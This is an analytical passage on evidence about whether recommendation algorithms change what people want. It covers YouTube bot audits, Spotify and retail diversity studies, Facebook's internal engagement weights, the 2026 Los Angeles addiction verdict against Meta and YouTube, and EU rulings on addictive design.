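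Among 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, most chose settings that resembled their answers to the values questionnaire, and the new order had almost no relation to X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, which fits the mismatch in the audit of X. But almost any new criterion would change the order this much, and the study asked people whether they could recognise their feeds rather than whether they preferred them. The sessions were also one-offs, so the study doesn't show whether people would keep using such a feed or how it would affect them.

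People might use the sliders to shut out values they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from what is typical in the population, and setting those limits democratically. This would keep feeds more varied, but it would also give other people some say over each user's feed.

### Whether reducing hostility is steering

The experiments on hostile and bridging posts tried to change how people feel about their opponents. If it is wrong for a feed to make people more hostile without their noticing, it may seem just as wrong to make them less hostile that way. Chenyan Jia, one of the lead authors of the X experiment, told Northeastern University that users basically couldn't notice the reranking, and 74% of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience. Unnoticed reranking is good experimental design, because people who don't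 know what has changed can't give the answers they think the researchers want. It would do badly on Ammann's test of legitimacy as a permanent feature of a platform, because people can't correct an influence they are unaware of.

Someone also has to define hostility before a feed can rank hostile posts lower. A woman who writes that the other party is a danger to democracy may be exaggerating or may be right. If she is right, a feed that ranks her posts lower makes its readers calmer but less well informed. One of the eight features in the X experiment was biased judgement of politically contested facts, which a language model can't detect without a standard for which judgements are biased.

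The main reply is that a feed must have some order, and no order is neutral. X's ranking already affects how its users feel, whether or not anyone at the company intends it to. On this view, moving hostile posts down removes an influence that the platform had added. The Bluesky trial gives this some support, because the engagement-based feed led people to see others as more hostile than the chronological feed did. If hostile posts give a misleading picture of the other side, a feed with fewer of them may bring people's feelings closer to the facts. Jia also stressed that the researchers removed no posts because of concerns about censorship, and participants could still find the hostile ones if they scrolled far enough. Stray and colleagues say that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement.

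This reply refutes the idea that platforms could avoid influencing people by keeping their current rankings. But not every influence is equally acceptable, and much depends on whether the system is rewarded for changing people. The rankings in these experiments scored posts by rules that did not reward changes in the reader, so they would not count as user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans' test. A platform that trained its algorithm to lower users' polarization scores would be rewarding such changes. Setting a target for how people should feel is less safe than setting a rule about which posts to promote, because the algorithm could meet the target by hiding politics altogether or by making people think less of their own party.

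It also matters whether people choose the ranking. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, which will let Bluesky users pick or create feeds of this kind. Someone who picks a feed to see less hostility is directing the change, much as Daniel did when he set out to like jazz. But the angriest users may be the least likely to pick such a feed. Making it the default would reach more of them, largely because most people never change their settings.

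## Long-term records of what people watch, hear and read

Tastes might drift, narrow or converge too slowly to show up in the single viewing sessions that Liu and colleagues ran, or even in trials lasting a few months. Streaming services, shops and market researchers have records that cover months or years, but most of the people in them were not part of a randomized experiment, so they are hard to interpret.

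The same change in a person's viewing history can have different causes, and the history alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Suppose 5 of every 100 videos a woman watched in January were far-right, and 20 of every 100 in December. In January, YouTube recommended 20 such videos for every 100 she watched, and she clicked on a quarter of them. If it recommended 80 in December and she still clicked on a quarter, her taste hadn't changed. If it still recommended 20 and she clicked on them all, her taste had probably changed, though an election or a new friend might have been the cause. Or she might always have liked such videos and only recently found a website that links to them.

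### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the recommender's contribution to what people watch from the viewer's own. They picked 125 histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Far-right viewing dominated only about 1% of the histories in their larger sample, but they deliberately took 93 of the 125 from this group because such viewers rarely volunteer for experiments.

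For each history, four bots (programs logged in to their own Google accounts) watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three ignored the person's later choices and followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the last took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers scored each video by the politics of its channel and subtracted:

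preference = partisanship of the real person's path − partisanship of the recommended path

On their scale, the average video scores 0, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. In a made-up example, if a man's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the sidebar bot's average 0.12, the 0.08 difference measures his preference for more partisan videos than YouTube was offering him.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and for bots that also subscribed to a far-right viewer's three most visited channels.

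Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier research found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later, but hadn't established whether the viewer or YouTube was responsible. After a burst, the real people watched more partisan videos than the bots did, by a larger margin than usual. The burst therefore seems to have reflected a change in what the person wanted, rather than triggered many similar recommendations.

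In a second experiment, bots that had watched far-right videos switched to videos a centrist had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 views. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they stayed longer if the bot had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. Someone who loses interest in such videos can evidently change what YouTube recommends by watching other things. This counts in YouTube's favour on Ammann's test of whether people can still correct a change.

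The weak point is the term "preference", which covers every difference between a real person and a program that clicks blindly, including links from other sites and a habit of picking the most extreme video on offer. It also includes any taste that YouTube created earlier. If recommendations had moved a man towards the far right before 2021, all four bots would start from his altered history, and the subtraction would count his altered taste as his own preference. Switching off X's algorithm had the same limitation, because it couldn't reveal effects that had already happened.

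The study is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing these viewers toward more extreme videos in early 2023, when the bots ran, but much weaker evidence about how they came to like such videos. It also doesn't show what the recommender did before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The records exclude viewing on phones, and the bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days.

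### Artificial accounts that drift to the extremes

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) write in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that earlier audits with artificial accounts found that blindly following recommendations leads to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. They add that records of real users suggest people mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links on other websites.

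Both findings can be right. Suppose one in ten recommended videos is extreme. A bot that clicks at random will watch extreme videos 10% of the time. Among 100 real viewers, 98 might always skip them and two might choose them half the time, so extreme videos would make up only 1% of what the group watches. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues built a simulation in which extreme topics appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to everyone else. Their simulated recommender suggests what similar users have watched, so people skipping extreme videos can lead it to recommend them less.

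The audits and the counterfactual bots also measure different things. An artificial account that drifts from neutral videos to partisan ones shows that the recommendations lean in some direction. Blaming the recommender for a person's viewing requires knowing what that person would have watched without it. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* reports that most of the audits it covers ignored personalisation, and that many followed random paths from one recommended video to another. Only two recent audits followed real users, with a browser plug-in.

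Results from artificial accounts vary with the platform and the date. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right, and reports a leftward lean. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a skew towards Republican videos. To check whether this was simply because Republican videos were more popular, its researchers modelled what the bots would have seen if only measures such as views, likes, shares and follower numbers had determined the recommendations.

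*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such findings are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. In its tests, watching a video personalised a bot's feed more than following the video's creator did, and likes mattered only when the bot liked videos on a consistent theme. When a bot kept watching videos with chosen hashtags, the share of such videos in its feed rose steadily. Because a bot has no tastes that could change, these experiments can show how quickly a feed adapts to a viewer, but not how the feed changes the viewer.

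### Narrower listening on Spotify

Politics is a small part of what people watch and hear, and the wider worry is that recommendations narrow people's tastes in general. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, using the listening records of more than 100 million people.

They placed every song in a 40-dimensional space, in which songs that often appear on the same playlists lie close together. A listener's score is the average similarity between the songs they play and the centre of their listening:

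GS = (1/Σwⱼ) × Σ wⱼ × cos(sⱼ, μ)

Here sⱼ is the position of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it, and μ is the average position of all their plays. The cosine is 1 for two songs in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A lower score means more varied listening: a person who plays only one kind of song scores 1, while one who splits their plays equally between two kinds at right angles scores 0.71.

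The researchers measured how varied each paying subscriber's listening was, separately for songs the person had chosen (for example, by searching or from their own collection) and songs Spotify had chosen. The vast majority listened to more varied music when choosing for themselves. Subscribers whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted from Spotify's selections towards their own collections.

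Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the algorithm narrows people's taste, because people may use a personalised radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. The "algorithmic" category also includes playlists put together by editors, and *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of another set of streaming records, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on variety, depending on the listener.

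Anderson and colleagues also found that the variety in a person's listening is a stable trait. Listeners' scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores a month later and at 0.56 with their scores a year later. These correlations are limited evidence against drift because the scores compared here are ranks among equally active listeners. If everyone's taste had narrowed by the same amount, the ranks would not have moved. A listener who switched from heavy metal to jazz could also keep the same score.

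A randomised experiment with podcasts gives firmer evidence of cause and effect. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, compared Spotify users who got personalised podcast recommendations with users shown popular podcasts. According to a later version of the paper, the experiment covered about 900,000 people in 17 countries. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 28.90% and made each person's selection 11.51% less diverse, but across all users, the podcasts streamed became 5.96% more diverse.

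### Shoppers who become more alike

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment at a large North American online retailer with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw no recommendations, and others saw recommendations based on what other customers had viewed or bought. Recommendations concentrated the retailer's sales on fewer products, especially when they were based on purchases. Yet an individual shopper's range of products did not always shrink, and could even grow, because people explored new kinds of product but similar people explored the same ones.

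Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) had predicted this in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, using a theoretical model and simulations. For example, four shoppers might each buy one book, on gardening, chess, sailing and baking. A recommender then suggests the same thriller to all four, and they all buy it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Titles per shopper | 1 | 2 |
| Titles any two shoppers share | 0 | 1 |
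| Best-selling title's share of sales | 25% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient of sales across the five titles | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each of the four shoppers now reads more widely, and they have more books in common. The gardening book sells as many copies as before, but its market share has halved. Similarly, Lee and Hosanagar found that sales of niche products rose, but by less than sales of popular ones.

The podcast result is consistent with this example if the shop starts by suggesting the thriller to everyone. When it switches to personal recommendations, the gardener gets a second gardening book and the chess player a second chess book. Each person's reading becomes narrower, while the shop sells a wider range of books. Whether recommendations broaden or narrow consumption therefore depends heavily on what they replace.

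Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014), in *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, also found that people became more alike after they started getting recommendations from a music service. This was partly because they bought more music and so were more likely to own the same things, but they also bought a more similar mix. The study compared users with a control group, without random assignment. The researchers say that they measured overlap in what people consumed and not their underlying preferences, since the overlap could grow just because people had heard of more of the same artists.

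### Popular recommendations and uniform tastes

Ammann infers a pressure towards simpler and more uniform values partly from popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. The records sometimes support the first step of this inference, that popularity bias makes people's consumption more alike, but they don't support the second, that their values also become simpler and more uniform. If a shop recommends the same popular products to similar people, their purchases may well converge, but the podcast experiment shows that personalisation can also make consumption diverge. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) sensibly treats concentration, homogenisation, polarisation and radicalisation as separate outcomes, since evidence for one may be evidence against another. For example, if each person's values become simpler but less like other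 people's, the population is polarising rather than homogenising.

These studies don't support the second step, from similar purchases to similar wants. The four shoppers may always have liked thrillers but never heard of this one, or they may have bought it, disliked it and gone back to their hobbies.

Spotify is also a poor fit for Ammann's reason for expecting the pressure, which is that firms profit from predictable customers. Among equally active users, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, and free users with varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. Variety may not be the cause, because people who love music may both explore more and pay more. But a company that believed these figures would have a reason to broaden its customers' tastes.

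The podcast experiment gives the best hint of an effect on taste. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations can also affect the variety of what people choose for themselves in parts of the app that the recommender doesn't fill. But someone who discovers a football podcast through a recommendation and later searches for the next episode has changed their listening without necessarily liking football more.

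### When a small interest keeps growing

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, set out the mathematics of the Facebook model in which a slight preference keeps growing. The system gives each item a score s for a particular user, and converts it into a predicted probability σ(s) that the user will like the item. A score of zero means 50%. The user's real probability of liking it is

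π = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. The drift function r has the same sign as the score and shrinks for very high or very low scores, because people with firm opinions are harder to influence.

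Take an item with a score of 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.2. The system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like it, but the real chance is 69%. Suppose the system fully corrects its estimate from the user's responses. With the new score, the real chance becomes 75%, and so on. An item that starts at 38% falls to 31% in the same way. (In the actual model the system corrects itself by small steps, so the change is more gradual.)

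Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never settles. The system would stop updating only at complete indifference, where every score is zero, and even the smallest initial preference moves it away from that point. The proof assumes only that the user has some sensitivity, the system starts with some estimate of their taste, and the items vary in all the features the system tracks. In simulations, items that made up as little as 0.1% of the catalogue still reached users with an affinity for them, by way of milder items of a similar kind.

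The proof is only as reliable as the drift function, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They tested the model on real film and song ratings but used the ratings only to set the starting point, and the formula produced every later change in taste. They also defined the user's real preference as the system's estimate plus a push in the same direction, so the model can't represent a user who grows bored with too much of one thing.

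The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. The researchers selected users for whom more than 25% of recommended videos over a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook allows but considers potentially problematic. For half of them, about 37,000 people, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, these users saw progressively fewer of the videos than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The company's summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the rise as 2%.

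This result is useful because a ranking designed to maximise engagement had apparently been showing these people more of the videos than was good even for engagement. It contrasts with the experiment that hid toxic posts, in which people spent less time on Facebook, though this result concerns likes and comments rather than time. The paper gives no margin of error for the 2%. The experiment also doesn't confirm the theory, because the videos became rarer when the researchers lowered their scores, and nobody tested whether users' interest in them had grown beforehand or faded afterwards.

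### Donated watch histories

Outsiders can now study such questions without a company's help, because European and British data protection law lets people request their own records and pass them on. TikTok's records are especially useful because the app plays one video after another. A person's history therefore lists much of what the app offered as well as what the person chose to finish, and the gap between two start times roughly measures viewing time. For the woman on YouTube, records like these would help to distinguish a change in the recommendations from a change in her response to them.

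Long-term records of what people watch, hear and read are hard to get. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users about addiction and invited them all to donate their data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never came back, probably because they worried about privacy. That left 227, or one in seven, and the study accepted only histories covering at least 90 days. People who donate months of viewing history may differ from those who refuse, perhaps most of all in how they feel about their viewing.

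Researchers have used earlier data donations to study how long people watch over several months and how their likes relate to the accounts they follow. Others combined donated histories with bots to estimate how much TikTok sticks to a user's known interests and how much it tries new ones. But *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that it had not linked how users change over time to the recommendations they receive.

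A much larger project may do so. ConsumerAffairs' *Researchers launch major study into TikTok algorithm's impact on teens* (2026) describes a four-year study, led by Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, that uses archives donated by more than 10,000 adolescents in the United Kingdom. Homa Hosseinmardi, who led the work on counterfactual bots, is one of her collaborators. The researchers want to know what young people see on TikTok, how the algorithm affects them and how passive watching relates to mental health.

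Even this archive will record what people watch, but not what they want. The addiction study surveyed people as well as collecting their histories, but it asked about symptoms, not tastes. None of the long-term studies of videos, music or shopping had people rate the same items outside the feed at the beginning and again a year later. Adding these ratings would be fairly cheap with the 10,000 teenagers who have already agreed to take part.

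## Company documents, trials and regulators' findings

Companies hold records that outside researchers rarely see, such as the results of their own tests and the reasons managers gave for changing a ranking. Leaks and lawsuits have made some of these public. A list of weights or a growth target is good evidence of what a company rewarded or wanted. An employee's memo is good evidence of what the employee believed and what the memo's readers knew, but the employee may have been wrong. Journalists and lawyers also choose which documents to publish, and they have little reason to pick reassuring ones. Courts and regulators decide legal questions, which can be quite different from the question of whether a feed changes what people want.

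### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. Staff called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said research had found passive viewing worse for well-being than interacting with people, and that he expected users to spend less time on Facebook.

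*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company gave each interaction points to measure whether the change was working.

| Interaction | Points |
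|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without these multipliers, a baby photo with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would earn 350 points. A post about race with 50 likes and 40 significant comments would earn 1,250, even if most of the commenters were furious.

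Facebook gave emoji reactions extra weight before the MSI change. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that it began counting a reaction as five likes in 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to their emphasis on anger, because "love" and "haha" got the same weight as "angry". According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger emotional impression. The weights therefore show that Facebook rewarded strong reactions, but they don't establish that it set out to make people angry. However, an employee warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

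Facebook had also surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT, a local news outlet that reported on the documents. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook used their answers to adjust its weights for different relationships, so the formula was partly based on stated preferences. Yet the points for different types of interaction still varied by a factor of 30, which is hard to reconcile with what respondents said mattered most.

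### What Facebook's staff found

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best. A list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm because BuzzFeed's traffic had recently fallen, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Other researchers noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A separate outside analysis from 2019, summarised by Nieman Lab, found that the algorithm change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns, and that "angry" reactions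 dominated many pages.

In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But in tests that August, the new ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined. So Facebook accepted less viewing in exchange for more return visits. This is direct evidence for Ammann's point that a company can plan further ahead than its ranking model does. But people may have come back just to see who had replied to them, so it isn't evidence that Facebook profited by changing anyone's tastes.

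The documents are most useful as evidence of how ranking changes what people publish, which experiments with individual users can't detect. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If they did, the ranking also affected voters who had never used Facebook.

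These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative may prefer to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz cite outside research showing that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes came before the ranking change and could explain much of the increase. The change also did not help every partisan publisher. The right-wing site Breitbart lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, compared with 13% for BuzzFeed and 12% for ABC News.

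### The fixes Facebook considered

Employees proposed several remedies. In April 2019, one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. For example, a woman with little interest in a post about immigration was more likely to be shown it if her cousins were expected to argue about it after she shared it.

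In early tests, reducing this factor for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. According to her memo, he was open to testing but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts.

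Stepanov's memo is the strongest evidence of intent in these documents, although it is her summary of a conversation. It suggests Zuckerberg knew of a way to reduce false and divisive content and made its wider use depend on the effect on engagement. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Stone was right about the history, as Cunningham's review of polarization suggests, but Facebook's staff had made the narrower claim that the new ranking made Facebook an angrier place.

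The findings in the reported memos are about what people posted, saw and commented on. None of the memos describes a test of whether users came to prefer angry posts.

### The Los Angeles trial

The first lawsuit over social media addiction to reach an American jury produced more documents. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified as K.G.M. and her lawyers called Kaley. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her age when she started using Instagram as 11. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to count the likes on her posts, withdrew from family and friends, and developed depression and body dysmorphia while comparing herself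 with others. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

Her complaint covered recommendation algorithms as well as infinite scrolling, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals*. At trial her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The court told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos.

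The Express Tribune's *Meta's Zuckerberg denies at LA trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026) reports that jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time on the app by double-digit percentages. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram that had average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that Meta no longer set goals for time spent and that the milestones were a "gut check" for managers. He also said that people use a service more when it gives them a good experience.

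The milestones are good evidence that managers wanted a 15% increase in use and tracked it. They can't rule out Zuckerberg's explanation, because better content and more compulsive content can lengthen sessions by the same amount, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model illustrates. Other documents are more directly about children. A 2018 presentation included the advice that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", and a memo reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13.

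Jurors also saw a Meta study in which teenagers with difficult lives were more likely to say they used Instagram habitually or without meaning to. The finding suggests that Meta knew which children were most at risk, but it also fits Meta's argument that troubles at home had caused Kaley's problems.

### The defence and the verdict

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that people should distinguish clinical addiction from "problematic use", and pointed out that psychology has no official diagnosis of social media addiction. Quynh Hoang, a lecturer in marketing at the University of Leicester, describes his testimony alongside her own interviews with 32 people who considered themselves excessive users. One said they were already doing things on their phone before they were fully conscious in the morning. Because the interviewees were chosen for heavy use, the interviews don't show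 how common this is, but they illustrate why the lack of a diagnosis doesn't settle whether a product is harmful.

Meta's lawyers stressed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers compared it to television and said she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for an average of about a minute a day since the feature began. That figure doesn't cover longer videos, which can also autoplay.

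Her lawyers had to show that each company had been negligent and that its negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. They did not have to prove that she had a clinical addiction or that the apps were the only cause of her suffering. On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury decided that her lawyers had proved their case against both companies. It also found that both had acted with malice, which made punitive damages possible. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the award as $3 million in compensation plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the $6 million was 70%.

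Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026) and also refused to set the verdict aside. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week. Huamani (2026), in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*, expects the companies to set out their arguments in later filings. Both had argued throughout that the case intruded on Section 230, so an appeal court could reject the distinction between design and content on which the verdict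 depends. Press coverage up to early November mentioned no decision on either appeal.

### Negligence and changed preferences

The verdict was that two companies failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped to harm one woman. It does not establish that their recommenders changed what she wanted. A feature can harm someone by reinforcing a habit she dislikes throughout, and experiments on autoplay and self-control suggest that this is common.

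Some of Kaley's testimony sounds like a change in preferences. She presumably didn't crave likes before she had an account. But a child's wants change a great deal between six and 20 anyway, and nobody could observe who she would have become without the apps. The jury didn't need to decide whether the apps had changed her preferences. By setting content aside, it also left out most of the subject of Ammann's argument, which is the effect of showing someone one video rather than another. And because she encountered the features together, the verdict doesn't show how much harm came from personalised ranking and how much from notifications or filters.

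Most of the later cases that might have tested these questions further have ended early. Novak Jones's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that the second Los Angeles trial ended on 2 November, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle with two teenage plaintiffs. The next test cases are due to start in March 2027. In August 2026, Meta also settled with nearly every US state and territory. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan's *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (2026) puts that settlement at $17.1 billion, while Novak Jones gives a maximum of $18 billion, of which $5 billion depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) mentions limits on daily screen time among the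 changes that rivals would have to match.

A settlement is weak evidence of harm because a company may pay to avoid the risk and expense of a trial. Settling can also keep better evidence from emerging. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that it spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents out of public view.

### Europe's case against addictive design

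Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), very large platforms must assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. A company can break these rules by ignoring a risk, even if nobody has measured the resulting harm. The European Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a platform injured a particular person.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised" recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also considered TikTok's time-management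 tools too easy to dismiss and said that parental controls demand time and skill from parents. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026).

On 10 July, the European Commission reached much the same preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta failed to consider how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission considered even the time limits that Meta turns on by default for teenagers easy to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues' experiment had more encouraging results for time limits, but it tested them on adult volunteers.

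The Commission wants both companies to introduce effective screen-time breaks and alter their recommenders. It suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll "over time", and that Meta switch off infinite scroll and autoplay by default. It also wants Meta's recommender to be "less engagement-oriented". This would require changing the ranking objective, but the Commission doesn't say what should replace engagement or how to check that the change was large enough.

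The Commission based both sets of findings on the companies' risk reports and internal data, expert interviews and a review of scientific research. It says that constant new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode", but it doesn't name the studies behind this claim in its announcements, so outsiders can't yet judge how well they support it. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, questions the legality of the findings against Meta. The Commission didn't impose a penalty with either announcement. Meta may inspect the file and reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the final decision goes against Meta, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

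A separate part of the Meta investigation relates more closely to preference change. The Commission is examining whether the recommenders on Facebook and Instagram create "rabbit holes" that exploit minors' vulnerability and inexperience. As of July, it was still investigating and had announced no finding.

### Rules about ranking

Some laws let people opt out of personalised ranking instead of requiring the company to redesign it. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. That version can still rank by engagement. For example, a list of the country's most-commented videos would comply, and could be full of quarrels. Removing personalisation may still be worthwhile, since separate rankings for different groups encouraged extreme reading in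 D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations.

The DSA leaves users to choose the alternative themselves, and having the right to switch doesn't mean that they do. The closest figure on actual use comes from Gauthier and colleagues' trial of American X users, 24% of whom normally used the chronological feed. Those who used it had chosen it for many reasons, and Europeans on TikTok may behave quite differently.

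In 2024, California and New York passed laws that turn personalized feeds off by default for minors. Platforms need a parent's consent to give minors feeds based on their personal data, though children can still see posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. Both laws also restrict notifications at night, which bring children back to the platforms. The laws' effect depends on how many parents consent and on whether platforms can tell who is a child. There seems to be no good public evidence yet on consent rates. In an email shown to the Los Angeles jury, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, questioned whether the company could enforce its age limits, which he told colleagues "are unenforced (unenforceable?)".

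Florida's ban on accounts for children under 14 and Australia's for those under 16 restrict access to social media but don't change how feeds are ranked for everyone else. In 2026, Australia also proposed letting users of any age opt out of the algorithm and get a feed built around friends, family and pages they follow, under the slogan "my feed, my way". This proposal targets both personalised ranking and recommendations from strangers. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* quotes Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, who doubts that many people will opt out. She cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would turn personalised recommendations off.

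That figure reflects what people say they intend to do. The true figure could be lower if the setting is hard to find, or higher if platforms ask everyone directly. Most of Allcott and colleagues' participants used time limits after the researchers walked them through the settings. The way platforms present an opt-out can affect whether people use it, so lawmakers who want people to make a real choice need to specify how and when platforms offer it.

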